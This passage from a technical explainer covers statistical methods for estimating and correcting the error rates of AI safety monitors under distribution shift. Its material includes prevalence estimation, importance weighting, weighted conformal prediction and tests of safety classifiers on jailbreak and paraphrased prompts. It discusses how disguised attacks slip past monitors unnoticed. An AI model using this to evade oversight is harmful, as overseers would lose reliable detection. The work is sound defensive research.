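1. Adjust every score to the current estimate of prevalence, by multiplying the odds of harm by (current prevalence odds / source prevalence odds).
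2. Average the adjusted scores over all deployment exchanges. This average is the next estimate of prevalence.

Suppose the same monitor gives a score of 47% to exchanges it flags and 2.4% to those it passes, which are the correct probabilities of harm at the source prevalence of 10%. If it flags 31% of exchanges, the first average score is about 16%. This is the answer under covariate shift, where the old probabilities still hold. Under label shift, if harm is more common than before, each exchange is also more likely to be harmful than its old score indicates. Each later round therefore updates the scores using the latest estimate and averages them again. The next rounds give 22%, 25% and 28%, and the estimate settles at 30%, matching the formula.

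These steps raise the likelihood, the probability of the deployment data given the estimated prevalence. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure could stop at a local peak. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved that the likelihood is concave, so any local peak is also the global one.

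The method needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the exchanges with a score of 30% are harmful. Neural networks' scores are often miscalibrated. Suppose the monitor gives flagged exchanges a score of 90% when the right figure is 47%. The likelihood method then estimates a prevalence of 39% in the example, instead of the true 30%. Even if the prevalence has stayed at the old 10%, the method estimates 21%.

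Alexandari and colleagues recommend that the operator first recalibrate the scores on held-out source data, using a method that can correct an overall tendency to score too high or too low. They also recommend using the average score on those data as the source prevalence, even if the labels give a different figure. In the overconfident example, that average is 17%. On unchanged traffic the method would start and stay there, so it would at least not change the scores.

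With suitable calibration, the likelihood method beat methods based on the confusion matrix in image experiments. Garg and colleagues (2020) found that the gain came from using finer scores. The likelihood method's mean squared error was up to ten times lower, but this advantage disappeared when they gave it only the information in the confusion matrix. Dividing the scores into more bins also reduced the error, although too many bins can overfit when labeled data are limited.

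According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026), these two approaches still dominate, and the paper's newer method beat the likelihood method on two standard image datasets. But researchers in this field usually create the shift by resampling labeled data, which guarantees that the label-shift assumption holds. Their experiments are good evidence about which method works best under that assumption, but not about whether it holds for live traffic.

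Even under these favorable conditions, the estimates can be off by several percentage points. Saerens and colleagues trained a network on two equally common classes and then tested it on data where one class had a true share of 10%. On average, the likelihood method estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion matrix method probably did worse partly because the researchers computed the matrix on the training data, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is. Using held-out data would avoid this problem. The estimates were still useful. At a true share of 10%, the likelihood correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% if the true share had been known.

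### What the correction repairs

Once the operator has the new prevalence, step 1 of the likelihood method gives the corrected probability for each exchange. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the odds of harm go up by a factor of about 3.9 for every exchange, so an old score of 21% becomes about 50%.

Because the factor is the same for all exchanges, the correction doesn't change their order, so AUROC stays the same. A well-disguised attack that scored below a harmless question before the correction still does afterwards.

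When the rate of harm changes, the monitor's threshold may need to change too. The last section's bell-curve monitor has mean scores of 0 for benign exchanges and 2.12 for harmful ones. If it should flag an exchange whenever harm is more likely than not, the right threshold at a prevalence of 10% is 2.10, with a TPR of 51% and an FPR of 1.8%. At 30%, the right threshold is 1.46, with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 7.2%. If prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, lowering the threshold to 1.46 cuts the share of wrong verdicts from 16% to about 13%.

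An operator who chose the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1% does not need to change it, because label shift does not affect that rate. The prevalence estimate is still useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, or whether 1% remains the right target.

Lipton and colleagues point out that correcting a classifier when no shift has occurred can damage it, so they propose correcting only after a test has detected a shift. If their three assumptions hold, prevalence has changed if and only if the distribution of verdicts has changed, so the operator only has to compare flag rates to test for a shift.

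### When harm is rare

Harm is much rarer in the first section's example, where the monitor has a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and a prevalence of 0.1%. It flags 1.079% of exchanges, and the formula correctly returns

(0.01079 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.001

But nearly all of the flag rate is false positives, and the estimate depends on the small difference that remains after subtracting them.

With 100,000 unlabeled exchanges, sampling error in the flag rate gives the prevalence estimate a standard error (its typical random error) of about 0.04 percentage points. This is tolerable when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a larger sample would reduce it.

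Uncertainty in the false-positive rate is the bigger problem. If developers measured the rate on 10,000 benign examples, its standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.79 gives an error of 0.13 points in the prevalence estimate, which is more than the prevalence itself. With both sources of error combined, the estimate is negative more than one time in five. More unlabeled data would not reduce the false-positive rate's contribution to the error. Reducing that contribution to 0.01 points would take about 1.6 million labeled benign examples.

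The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove has the same two parts. Let w be the list of ratios q(class)/p(class), ŵ the estimate of it, n the number of labeled source examples, m the number of unlabeled deployment examples and k the number of classes. Then, with high probability and enough labeled data,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C/σ²) · ( ‖w‖²·log n / n + k·log m / m )

where C is a constant and σ measures how far the confusion matrix is from being non-invertible. Unlabeled data shrink only the second term.

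The true-positive rate matters far less here. Estimating it from only 200 harmful examples adds an error of less than 0.004 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing a labeling budget to make the confidence interval as short as possible. For this monitor, that would mean labeling about 250 benign examples for every harmful one.

The operator can improve the estimate by using a stricter threshold for estimating prevalence than for blocking requests. In the bell-curve example with harmful scores centered on 3.17, a threshold of 3.72 has a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a true-positive rate of 29%. The error in the prevalence estimate from measuring the false-positive rate on the same 10,000 benign examples then falls from 0.13 percentage points to about 0.03.

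The other way is to estimate only the change in prevalence. Comparing two months removes the measured false-positive rate from the numerator:

change in π = (new flag rate − old flag rate) / (TPR − FPR)

With ten million exchanges in each month, the sampling error in this change is about 0.006 percentage points. If the true false-positive rate was the same in both months, the operator might therefore be able to tell that harm has risen by 0.05 points without knowing whether it rose from 0.1% or from 0.3%.

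The rare-class problem has come up in recent studies of language-model judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalog. On one dataset, the paper had only three labels for measuring one of the judge's error rates, and the correction pushed three of the four estimated rates below zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that handle customer transactions, which flagged nothing in one setting. The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate. This is correct if the judge's true-positive rate on those conversations is unknown. If that rate were known to be 20%, zero flags in 10,000 conversations would put the failure rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The paper's own estimate of roughly 20% can't be used directly in this calculation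 because it came from counting patterns of failure, not individual turns.

### Reporting a range

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 replaces the single estimate with a range. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) starts with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and for each verdict's share in deployment, then keeps every set of class ratios compatible with all of the intervals. Unlike most earlier methods, this one has a guarantee that holds for finite samples.

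The same idea is easy to apply to the rare-harm monitor. Suppose the intervals are 0.8% to 1.2% for the FPR, 74% to 86% for the TPR and 1.01% to 1.15% for the flag rate. A prevalence of zero is possible, because the FPR alone could explain the flag rate. The highest possible prevalence combines the lowest FPR and TPR with the highest flag rate:

(0.0115 − 0.008) / (0.74 − 0.008) ≈ 0.5%

So the honest answer is "somewhere between 0% and 0.5%". If each interval has 95% confidence, the range has at least 85%.

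Ignoring this uncertainty also affects anything the operator builds on the estimate. Li and colleagues tested prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. With 100 labeled and 100 unlabeled examples, sets based on a single estimate of the class ratios left out the right label more than 10% of the time.

*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate a probability distribution over the class shares. It also shares information between similar classes, because standard estimates are especially fragile for rare classes. This might help a monitor that distinguishes twenty kinds of harm, several of them alike, but a binary monitor has no similar classes to share information between.

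### When the error rates change

All of these ranges assume label shift. If the error rates in deployment differ from the measured ones, the estimate is off by

( π·(change in TPR) + (1 − π)·(change in FPR) ) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the rare-harm monitor's actual false-positive rate is 1.2% instead of 1%. The monitor then flags about 1.28% of exchanges, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.35%, about 3.5 times too high. If the actual rate is 0.8%, the estimate is negative. The false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 1.2% if just one benign request in 500 came from a new group of users whose requests the monitor always flags.

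New kinds of harm affect the estimate less, but in a more dangerous direction. The monitor's 80% true-positive rate is an average over different attacks. For example, two-thirds of attacks might be familiar ones that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and the rest newer ones that it catches 50% of the time. If those proportions reverse, the true-positive rate falls to 65%. Because the monitor misses more attacks, the estimated prevalence falls by about a fifth, even if attacks are just as common as before.

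The operator could treat familiar and newer attacks as separate classes, so that a change in their proportions counts as label shift. This requires labeled examples of both kinds of attack and a monitor that gives at least three different verdicts or score bands. The distributions of those outputs for the three classes (harmless inputs, familiar attacks and newer attacks) must also be linearly independent.

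*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses error rates from an audit of 288 items to correct a language-model judge's scores for 300 others. The corrected difference between two experimental conditions had an interval from −0.146 to 0.197, so it could be positive or negative. A larger audit would narrow the interval, but, as the paper notes, it wouldn't justify the assumption that the audited error rates apply to the other items.

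A monitor whose false-positive rate has drifted can still be good enough to detect a surge in attacks, even if it is useless for measuring the usual background rate. Suppose an attack campaign has raised prevalence to 5% and the false-positive rate has drifted from 1% to 1.2%. The formula gives 5.2%, which is close enough for any practical decision. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Learning to Test* for physical systems such as power grids. Their test uses unlabeled operating conditions to decide whether the rate of unsafe behavior exceeds a limit. When they deliberately broke an assumption much like label shift, the decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

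Robust estimation doesn't solve this problem. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) proves that when a small share of deployment examples belongs to none of the known classes, the error of the likelihood method depends on the size of that share, whatever those examples look like. This is reassuring when harm is common. But if 0.2% of traffic is unfamiliar and 0.1% is harmful, even an error no larger than the unfamiliar share could be twice the rate of harm.

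### Testing label shift with several score bands

A single flag rate is inconsistent with label shift only if it falls outside the range between the FPR and the TPR. Splitting the scores into bands makes the test stricter, because the same prevalence has to fit the share of scores in every band.

In the table, the upper two bands together make up the earlier monitor's flags. The last two rows both have a flag rate of 31%.

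| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign source data | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Harmful source data | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Deployment: prevalence rises to 30% | 69% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| Deployment: prevalence stays at 10%, new benign users | 69% | 24% | 7% |

An operator can apply the formula once with "middle or high" counted as a flag and once with only "high". If only prevalence has changed, rising to 30%, both calculations give 30%. In the last row they give 30% and 12%, so something besides prevalence must have changed.

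Lipton and colleagues describe a more general test for label shift. The operator reweights the source examples to match the estimated class shares, then compares them with the deployment examples on any chosen features. If label shift holds, the two sets should differ only by sampling error.

A failed test is informative, but the test can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose 10% of traffic is still harmful, but another 20% now consists of harmless security questions whose scores are spread over the three bands exactly as the scores of attacks are. The deployment data would then match the 30% row perfectly, so the test would pass no matter how much data was collected. The estimated prevalence would be 30%, three times the true rate.

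The test is also weak when harm is rare. Suppose prevalence is 0.1% and attackers learn to disguise their requests, so the share of attacks that score high falls from 50% to 20%. This lowers the share of all exchanges in the high band by 0.03 percentage points. That drop is about one standard error in a sample of 100,000 exchanges, so the test would usually miss the change.

### When a new class appears

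The methods above can't handle a class that is missing from the source data. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this case. It assumes that one new class can appear and that the known classes can change in prevalence, while the distribution of examples within each known class stays the same. The task is to estimate how common the new class is and identify which examples belong to it.

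The simplest version, called positive-unlabeled learning, has one known class. Suppose an operator's only labeled data are benign exchanges, spread over the three bands as in the table (90%, 9% and 1%). Deployment traffic is spread 81%, 13% and 6%. At most 90% of it can belong to the known benign class, since a larger share would put more than 81% of the traffic in the low band. So at least 10% belongs to a new class. The new class could be larger, because some of the traffic that looks like the known benign class might belong to it. Without a further assumption, any share from 10% to 100% fits the data.

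The operator can settle on 10% by assuming that the new class never produces a low score. If 20% of the new class does score low, the class's true share of traffic is about 13%. As long as the benign traffic hasn't changed, this mistake always makes the estimate too low, because new attacks that look ordinary get counted as ordinary traffic.

With several known classes, Garg and colleagues' open-set paper requires more. There must be some region of inputs that the new class never enters, and within it the distributions of the known classes must be linearly independent. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two different regions may seem to qualify and give different answers. Either of two stronger conditions is enough:

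- Each known class has some inputs that neither the other known classes nor the new class ever produces.
- The new class never overlaps with the known classes at all, and the distributions of the known classes are linearly independent.

For a monitor, the first condition means that some requests are certainly ordinary and others are certainly familiar attacks. The second means that a new attack never looks like anything in the source data. When conditions like these hold, the paper's method estimates how common each known class has become, reweights the source data to match, and looks for deployment data that the reweighted source data doesn't account for. On seven benchmarks made by altering real datasets, the method improved accuracy by 10–25% over more general methods.

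*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system trained only on authorized staff but used where visitors and intruders also appear. A safety monitor faces a harder problem because its familiar users change too. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove that the first of the two conditions is no longer enough if the known classes can change in ways other than prevalence. For any algorithm, there is then a problem on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though some classifier solves that problem perfectly.

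Their own method works if the new class is completely separable from the known ones and the source data cover every kind of familiar input. Those assumptions are reasonable for a new type of tumor on a microscope slide but harder to defend for a jailbreak, because its author may be trying to make it look like an ordinary request.

Another option is to assume something about the form of the change. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) allows the labeled class to look different in deployment, provided that the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old densities is a linear function of the chosen features. The paper places the same restriction on the ratio between the unlabeled class's density and the labeled class's old density. The prevalence is then identifiable, except that the two classes could be swapped. Assuming that harmful exchanges make up less than half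 of the traffic rules out the swap. The paper also provides a test of whether the labeled class has changed, which an operator could use to check whether known attacks still look the same. The test relies on the same assumption about form, so the operator has to defend that assumption on other grounds.

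## When can a change in the kinds of input be corrected?

Under covariate shift, each input is as likely to be harmful as before, so the source labels are still correct, but the source data contain too many examples of some kinds of input and too few of others. Importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to Shimodaira (2000), corrects this by counting some labeled examples more than others. It works well when a few broad kinds of input have become more or less common, and badly when the new traffic is unlike anything in the source data.

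### Reweighting the source labels

Each source example x gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

so an input that is three times as common in deployment counts three times. Let e(x) be the probability that the monitor's verdict on x is wrong. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both settings, and

Σₓ p(x)·w(x)·e(x) = Σₓ q(x)·e(x)

because p(x) cancels. The left side is the weighted error on the source data, which the operator can estimate from the old labels. The right side is the deployment error. The same weights also give the deployment true-positive and false-positive rates, and an operator can use them to move the threshold or refit the monitor.

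Suppose the source data are 10,000 labeled exchanges on two topics, and security questions then grow from 10% of traffic to 50%.

| | Coding | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source data | 90% | 10% |
| Share of deployment data | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Harmful | 1% | 20% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong verdicts | 1.1% | 14% |

If nothing has changed within each topic, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 2.4% to 7.5%. The overall false-positive rate rises from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the true-positive rate falls from 76% to 71%. The operator learns all of this without new labels. The label-shift formula from the last section would put prevalence at 13.7% instead of the true 10.5%, because the monitor's overall error rates have changed.

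Now suppose that 10% of deployment traffic is about chemistry, which never came up in the source data, and the other 90% is split evenly between coding and security. The weight for chemistry would be 0.10 divided by zero. The source labels cover only 90% of the traffic, and the monitor could be right about every chemistry question or wrong about all of them, so its overall error is between 6.8% and 16.8%. An operator who rescaled the weights to average 1 would still get 7.5%, which is the error on coding and security alone.

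This is why importance weighting requires overlap. The operator can tell from unlabeled data that chemistry is new, and could then have the monitor abstain on it, but can't tell from those data how often the monitor is wrong about it.

### Estimating the weights

With two topics, the operator can count. For inputs described by many numbers, the usual trick is to train a second classifier to tell source examples from deployment examples. If it gives x a probability c(x) of coming from deployment, then

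w(x) ≈ c(x) / (1 − c(x)) · (number of source examples / number of deployment examples)

as *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains. With 10,000 source and 20,000 deployment examples from the two topics, there are 1,000 security questions on the source side and 10,000 on the deployment side. A good classifier would give a security question odds of 10 to 1, and halving this gives the correct weight of 5.

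A classifier that separates the two sets perfectly would be useless for this purpose, because it would give every source example zero probability of coming from the other set, and so a weight of zero.

Weights are more reliable when somebody chose the sampling rates than when live traffic drifts away from the source data at rates nobody set. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) calibrates a detector on a labeled sample that, in one setting, contains 1% of the unsafe examples but half of the ordinary safe ones. Because these rates are known, weights can undo the 50-fold imbalance exactly.

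### How many labels are left?

Large weights make an estimate depend on few examples. A common rule of thumb for how many labels remain useful is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the two-topic example, the 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 3,600, which is a tolerable loss. But suppose the kind of request that makes up half of deployment was only 0.1% of the source data. Ten source examples would then each have a weight of 500 and the other 9,990 would each have a weight of about 0.5, so the effective sample size would be 40. One wrong label among those ten can move the estimated error by 5 percentage points. More unlabeled data would make the weights more accurate but would not add to the ten relevant labels.

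The problem gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and deployment shifts the mean of each by 0.3, which would be hard to notice in any one feature. With 10 features, 10,000 labels are worth about 4,100. With 50 features they are worth about 110, and with 100 features about one. Language-model embeddings have hundreds or thousands of features, although these are not independent.

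The standard remedies limit the weights and accept some bias in return. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* clips them to the 5th to 95th percentile range. Applied to the 10,000 source weights above, this would cut the ten weights of 500 to 0.5. The effective sample size would then be 10,000, its maximum, even though clipping had removed the correction entirely.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a gentler method, the relative density ratio. For inputs alone, this ratio is q(x) / (α·q(x) + (1 − α)·p(x)), which never exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.1 and weights rescaled to average 1, the estimated error in the two-topic example is 6.3% instead of the correct 7.5%. An operator can also raise every weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*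 (2026), the best power depends on things the operator doesn't know, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

### When correct weights make things worse

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues also prove that reweighting can make a monitor much worse, and that this harm may be undetectable from the available data. As in their other examples, each input has one feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags every input whose value is below a cutoff.

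In one example, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 are benign, and the rest are harmful. The best single cutoff is 0.7, with inputs above it classified as benign. It misclassifies only the harmful inputs above 0.9, which are 10% of the source data. But deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, so the same cutoff misclassifies every one of them.

Reweighting discards every source example below 0.9. The remaining ones are all harmful, so the refitted monitor moves its cutoff to 1 and flags all deployment traffic. There are two cases:

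| | Error without reweighting | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment inputs are harmful, as in the source data | 100% | 0% |
| Deployment inputs are benign | 0% | 100% |

The labeled source data and the unlabeled deployment data are identical in the two cases, so no test on them could show whether to reweight. In both cases, the weights are exactly right and overlap holds. The covariate shift assumption fails in the second case because inputs above 0.9 were harmful in the source data but are benign in deployment.

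This could happen to a monitor if requests for working exploit code came mostly from attackers in the source data, but mostly from a security company's staff after that company became a customer. Reweighting would then give more weight to labels that no longer apply.

The paper's proof uses a variant in which covariate shift holds in both cases but overlap fails, because source and deployment inputs above 0.9 alternate like the numbered points in the paper's other example. This makes the exact weights useless, but a method that only matches the two sets of inputs over intervals would still find weights that look excellent.

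### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

An operator may want a guarantee about each verdict instead of an estimate of the average error. Conformal prediction offers one kind by replacing the verdict with a prediction set, which for a monitor can contain "harmful", "benign", both or neither. A set with both labels is inconclusive.

The method needs labeled examples that the developers did not use to fit the monitor, called calibration examples. Each gets a calibration score that measures how badly the monitor did on that example, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the threshold is 0.7, the prediction set for a new exchange includes every label to which the monitor gives a probability of at least 30%. The set contains only "benign" if the monitor puts the probability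 of harm at 5%, and both labels if it puts the probability at 50%.

The set is guaranteed to include the true label with at least 90% probability if the new exchange comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. In that case, the exchange's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any monitor, but a poor one will produce more sets with both labels.

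Covariate shift breaks the argument. If a threshold covers 93% of coding questions and 63% of security questions, coverage is 90% in the source data of the two-topic example but only 78% in deployment. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. For a new exchange x, calibration example i counts for a share

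w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

and the new exchange's own share, w(x) over the same sum, counts as an infinitely high score. The threshold is the smallest value at which the shares of all scores up to it add up to 90%. Coverage is then at least 90% in deployment if covariate shift and overlap hold and the operator knows the weights. Multiplying all the weights by a constant makes no difference.

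The new exchange's own share keeps the method from relying on too few calibration examples. Suppose that only one of 1,000 calibration examples belongs to a rare kind, and that this kind has a weight of 500. A new exchange of that kind has a share of about a third. Since this is more than 10%, the threshold is infinite and the set includes both labels, which makes it clear that the method can't decide between them.

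Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting ranges of sound levels for 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, each with five features. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 90.2% of measurements without a shift and 82.2% with one. Under the shift, true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier raised it to 91.0%. Weighted coverage varied more from trial to trial than ordinary coverage did without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. The test was favorable because there were few features and the researchers created the shift by resampling, which ensured overlap.

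### Coverage of harmful exchanges

When harm is rare, a monitor that labels every exchange benign has high average coverage, so a safety team would want 90% coverage among harmful exchanges alone.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that source labels and unlimited unlabeled deployment data cannot in general determine the thresholds this requires. To apply its construction to a monitor, suppose that known attacks make up 1% of traffic, and that another 5% is a new group of exchanges that the monitor scores as safe. The new group could be entirely harmful or entirely benign. If it is harmful, it contains five-sixths of all harmful exchanges, so covering 90% of harmful exchanges requires including "harmful" in the prediction sets for at least 88% of the group. If it is benign, all of those inclusions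 are unnecessary, and they affect at least 4.4% of total traffic. The unlabeled data are the same in both cases, so a method that reaches 90% coverage in the first case must also make these unnecessary inclusions in the second.

Han and colleagues note that assuming either label shift or covariate shift with overlap removes the ambiguity.

Their experiments show that coverage can be high on average but very low for some classes. When an image classifier calibrated on clip art was used on photographs, its prediction sets covered 98.1% of images overall but only 19.2% in the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the source data raised coverage of the worst class to 86.4%. The same fix barely helped an action-recognition model moved to a different dataset, where coverage of the worst class stayed near zero.

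Labels from deployment solve the problem without any assumption about the shift. By Han and colleagues' formula, a monitor with two classes needs at least 42 labeled examples of each to guarantee 90% coverage in both with 95% confidence. With fewer examples of a class, it can guarantee this only by including that class's label in every prediction set. If 0.1% of inputs are harmful, finding 42 harmful examples by random sampling would take about 42,000 labels.

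### A test on safety classifiers

Leong tried both detecting a shift and correcting it on four safety classifiers. Two are small models with 86 million parameters, here called DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. The other two are Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which have 8 and 9 billion. There were five kinds of shifted data:

- harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o
- prompts rewritten in Singlish
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
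- real jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts with machine-optimized suffixes

Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, there were 800 combinations in total. The alarm compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of the first 100 or 200. It went off when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeded a threshold set on benign streams.

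The alarm eventually went off in all 800 streams. Leong counts 694 of these (86.8%) as valid detections, leaving out streams where it went off before the shift or also went off in a matching stream with no shift. With the smaller window, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average. Speed depended on the pairing of classifier and shift, with paraphrases taking 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa and 86 with ShieldGemma.

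These are good results for detecting a change in scores, but they provide little evidence about detecting a loss of accuracy. Because most of the shifted prompts were harmful, a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would also set off the alarm. In the long-text condition, the alarm went off even though the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

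Ordinary variety in benign prompts can also set off the alarm. When Leong replaced the uniform benign prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Shifts that affect only a small share of traffic are hard to detect. In a simulation, the alarm caught 80% of cases only when shifted prompts made up about 20% of traffic. A method that accumulates small deviations over time reached the same detection rate when they made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, its false-alarm rate on mixed traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

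After an alarm, the system estimated weights from the classifiers' embeddings and applied weighted conformal prediction with a 90% target. Leong tested this on three of the shifts, with 300 calibration examples. With every classifier's embeddings except DeBERTa's, the source-versus-deployment classifier separated the two sets perfectly. Every calibration example should then have had a weight near zero, but the software had a minimum weight of 0.1, so they all got the same weight, which corrects nothing. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 17.5%, and weighting raised it to only 19%. DeBERTa's went from 39.5% to 78.5%.

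The effective sample size for the three failed classifiers was about 300, the maximum possible. An operator who took a high value as a good sign would have concluded that the correction was working.

Leong also gave each new exchange a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own estimated weight, which removed the safeguard in Tibshirani and colleagues' method. The 300 calibration weights add up to 30. With its own estimated weight, a clearly separated deployment prompt would have had the maximum of 10, or 25% of the total weight of 40. The sets for all such prompts would then have included both labels, making the failure obvious.

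Perfect separation can mean that the two sets don't overlap, or that there are too few examples for the number of features. Leong checked the second possibility by splitting benign prompts at random into two groups. On Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings, a classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the examples used to fit it, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, about the same as guessing. So at least some of the separation came from overfitting. The same test found no such problem with DeBERTa, whose embeddings are the same size, and Leong did not run it on the two larger classifiers. Any operator who estimates weights this way should check the separation on held-out examples, which takes little effort.

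Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most restored useful weights. On the public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, both monitors failed again. Leong measured this gain on only one kind of shift.

These gains do not show that the monitor was repaired. The calibration examples were all benign and the shifted ones were all labeled harmful, so the probability of harm had changed and covariate shift did not hold. Raising the threshold for any reason would have increased coverage, because a higher threshold can only add labels to the sets. Leong did not measure how many sets contained both labels, so coverage of 88.5% might mean that the system recognized most jailbreaks, or that it left most prompts undecided by giving them both labels.

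### Weighting by broad groups

Tibshirani and colleagues suggest another way to handle high-dimensional inputs. If a simple variable causes the whole change, the operator can weight by that variable alone. In their example, a change in a population's ancestry changes its genetic measurements, so weighting by ancestry is enough. For a monitor, the variable might be topic, language or type of customer. The weights are then ratios of counts, and overlap is easy to check.

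Weighting by group requires the mix of exchanges within each group to stay the same, which is a strong assumption for broad groups. In the two-topic example, suppose that most of the new security questions come from a training company and only 2% of security questions are now harmful, down from 20%. The true prevalence is then 1.5%, but weighting by topic still gives an estimate of 10.5%. Splitting the security group by type of customer would correct this only if the source data included labeled exchanges from training companies.

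## Why can no adaptation recover a missing feature?

Adaptation can change how a monitor uses its input, but it can't add information to that input. For example, an operator can weight exchanges by customer type only if somebody records each customer's type. Often the monitor's input lacks the fact that separates harmful from benign exchanges, as in Anthropic's example of a penetration test that reads like an attack.

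### The error floor

A monitor's representation of an example x, written φ(x), is the set of features it reads. For a text classifier, this is the text it receives, and for an activation probe, it is the hidden states. An operator can refit the weights, move the threshold or replace the whole classifier, but the new monitor still computes its verdict from φ(x), so it gives the same verdict to any two examples with the same φ(x).

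Take all the deployment examples that share one representation v. If the monitor flags them, it is wrong about the benign ones. If it passes them, it is wrong about the harmful ones. Its error within this group is at least the smaller of the two shares, and averaging over all groups gives

error ≥ Σᵥ q(v) · min( q(harm|v), q(benign|v) )

Randomizing the monitor's decisions cannot lower this minimum error, because the expected error in each group would still lie between the two shares. The proof holds however much data is used to choose the monitor, so even unlimited deployment labels could reduce the error only to this minimum.

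Suppose an AI agent runs commands on a company's computers, and the monitor reads each command but not the name of the machine. One command deletes a database, which is routine on a test machine but a disaster on a production machine. Production machines account for 5% of this command's runs in the source data and 40% in deployment, so a monitor that passes the command goes from being wrong 5% of the time to 40%. Flagging it instead would be wrong 60% of the time, so no monitor that reads only the command can have an error rate below 40% on these runs. A monitor that also read the machine's name could get every run right.

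The unlabeled data don't show this. If the command is as common as before, the flag rate, the distribution of scores and every other statistic of the monitor's input stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which only the relationship between features and outcomes changed. All of the paper's label-free warning measures moved by exactly zero, in every time window and in both domains. This was inevitable because the measures don't use outcomes, but it shows that steady measures don't guarantee that a monitor still works.

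Labels can't lower the floor, but they would still help the operator decide whether to flag the command. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and missing a harmful run is ten times as bad. At the old harmful rate of 5%, the average loss per run is 0.5 if the monitor passes the command and 0.95 if it flags it, so the monitor should pass it. At the new rate of 40%, passing loses 4 and flagging loses 0.6, so the operator should flag every run or send them all to somebody who can see the machine's name. Twenty labels would usually be enough to notice the change, since about one run in twenty would be harmful at the old rate and about eight at the new one.

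This is concept shift if the command is the only feature, but it is only covariate shift if the machine is a feature too, and the weighting in the last section would then correct it. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives a medical example, in which a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity is then used on recent smokers at a rehabilitation center. The risk of disease for a given level of obesity has changed, but if smoking is the only unrecorded variable that changed, the risk for a given level of both obesity and smoking is the same as before.

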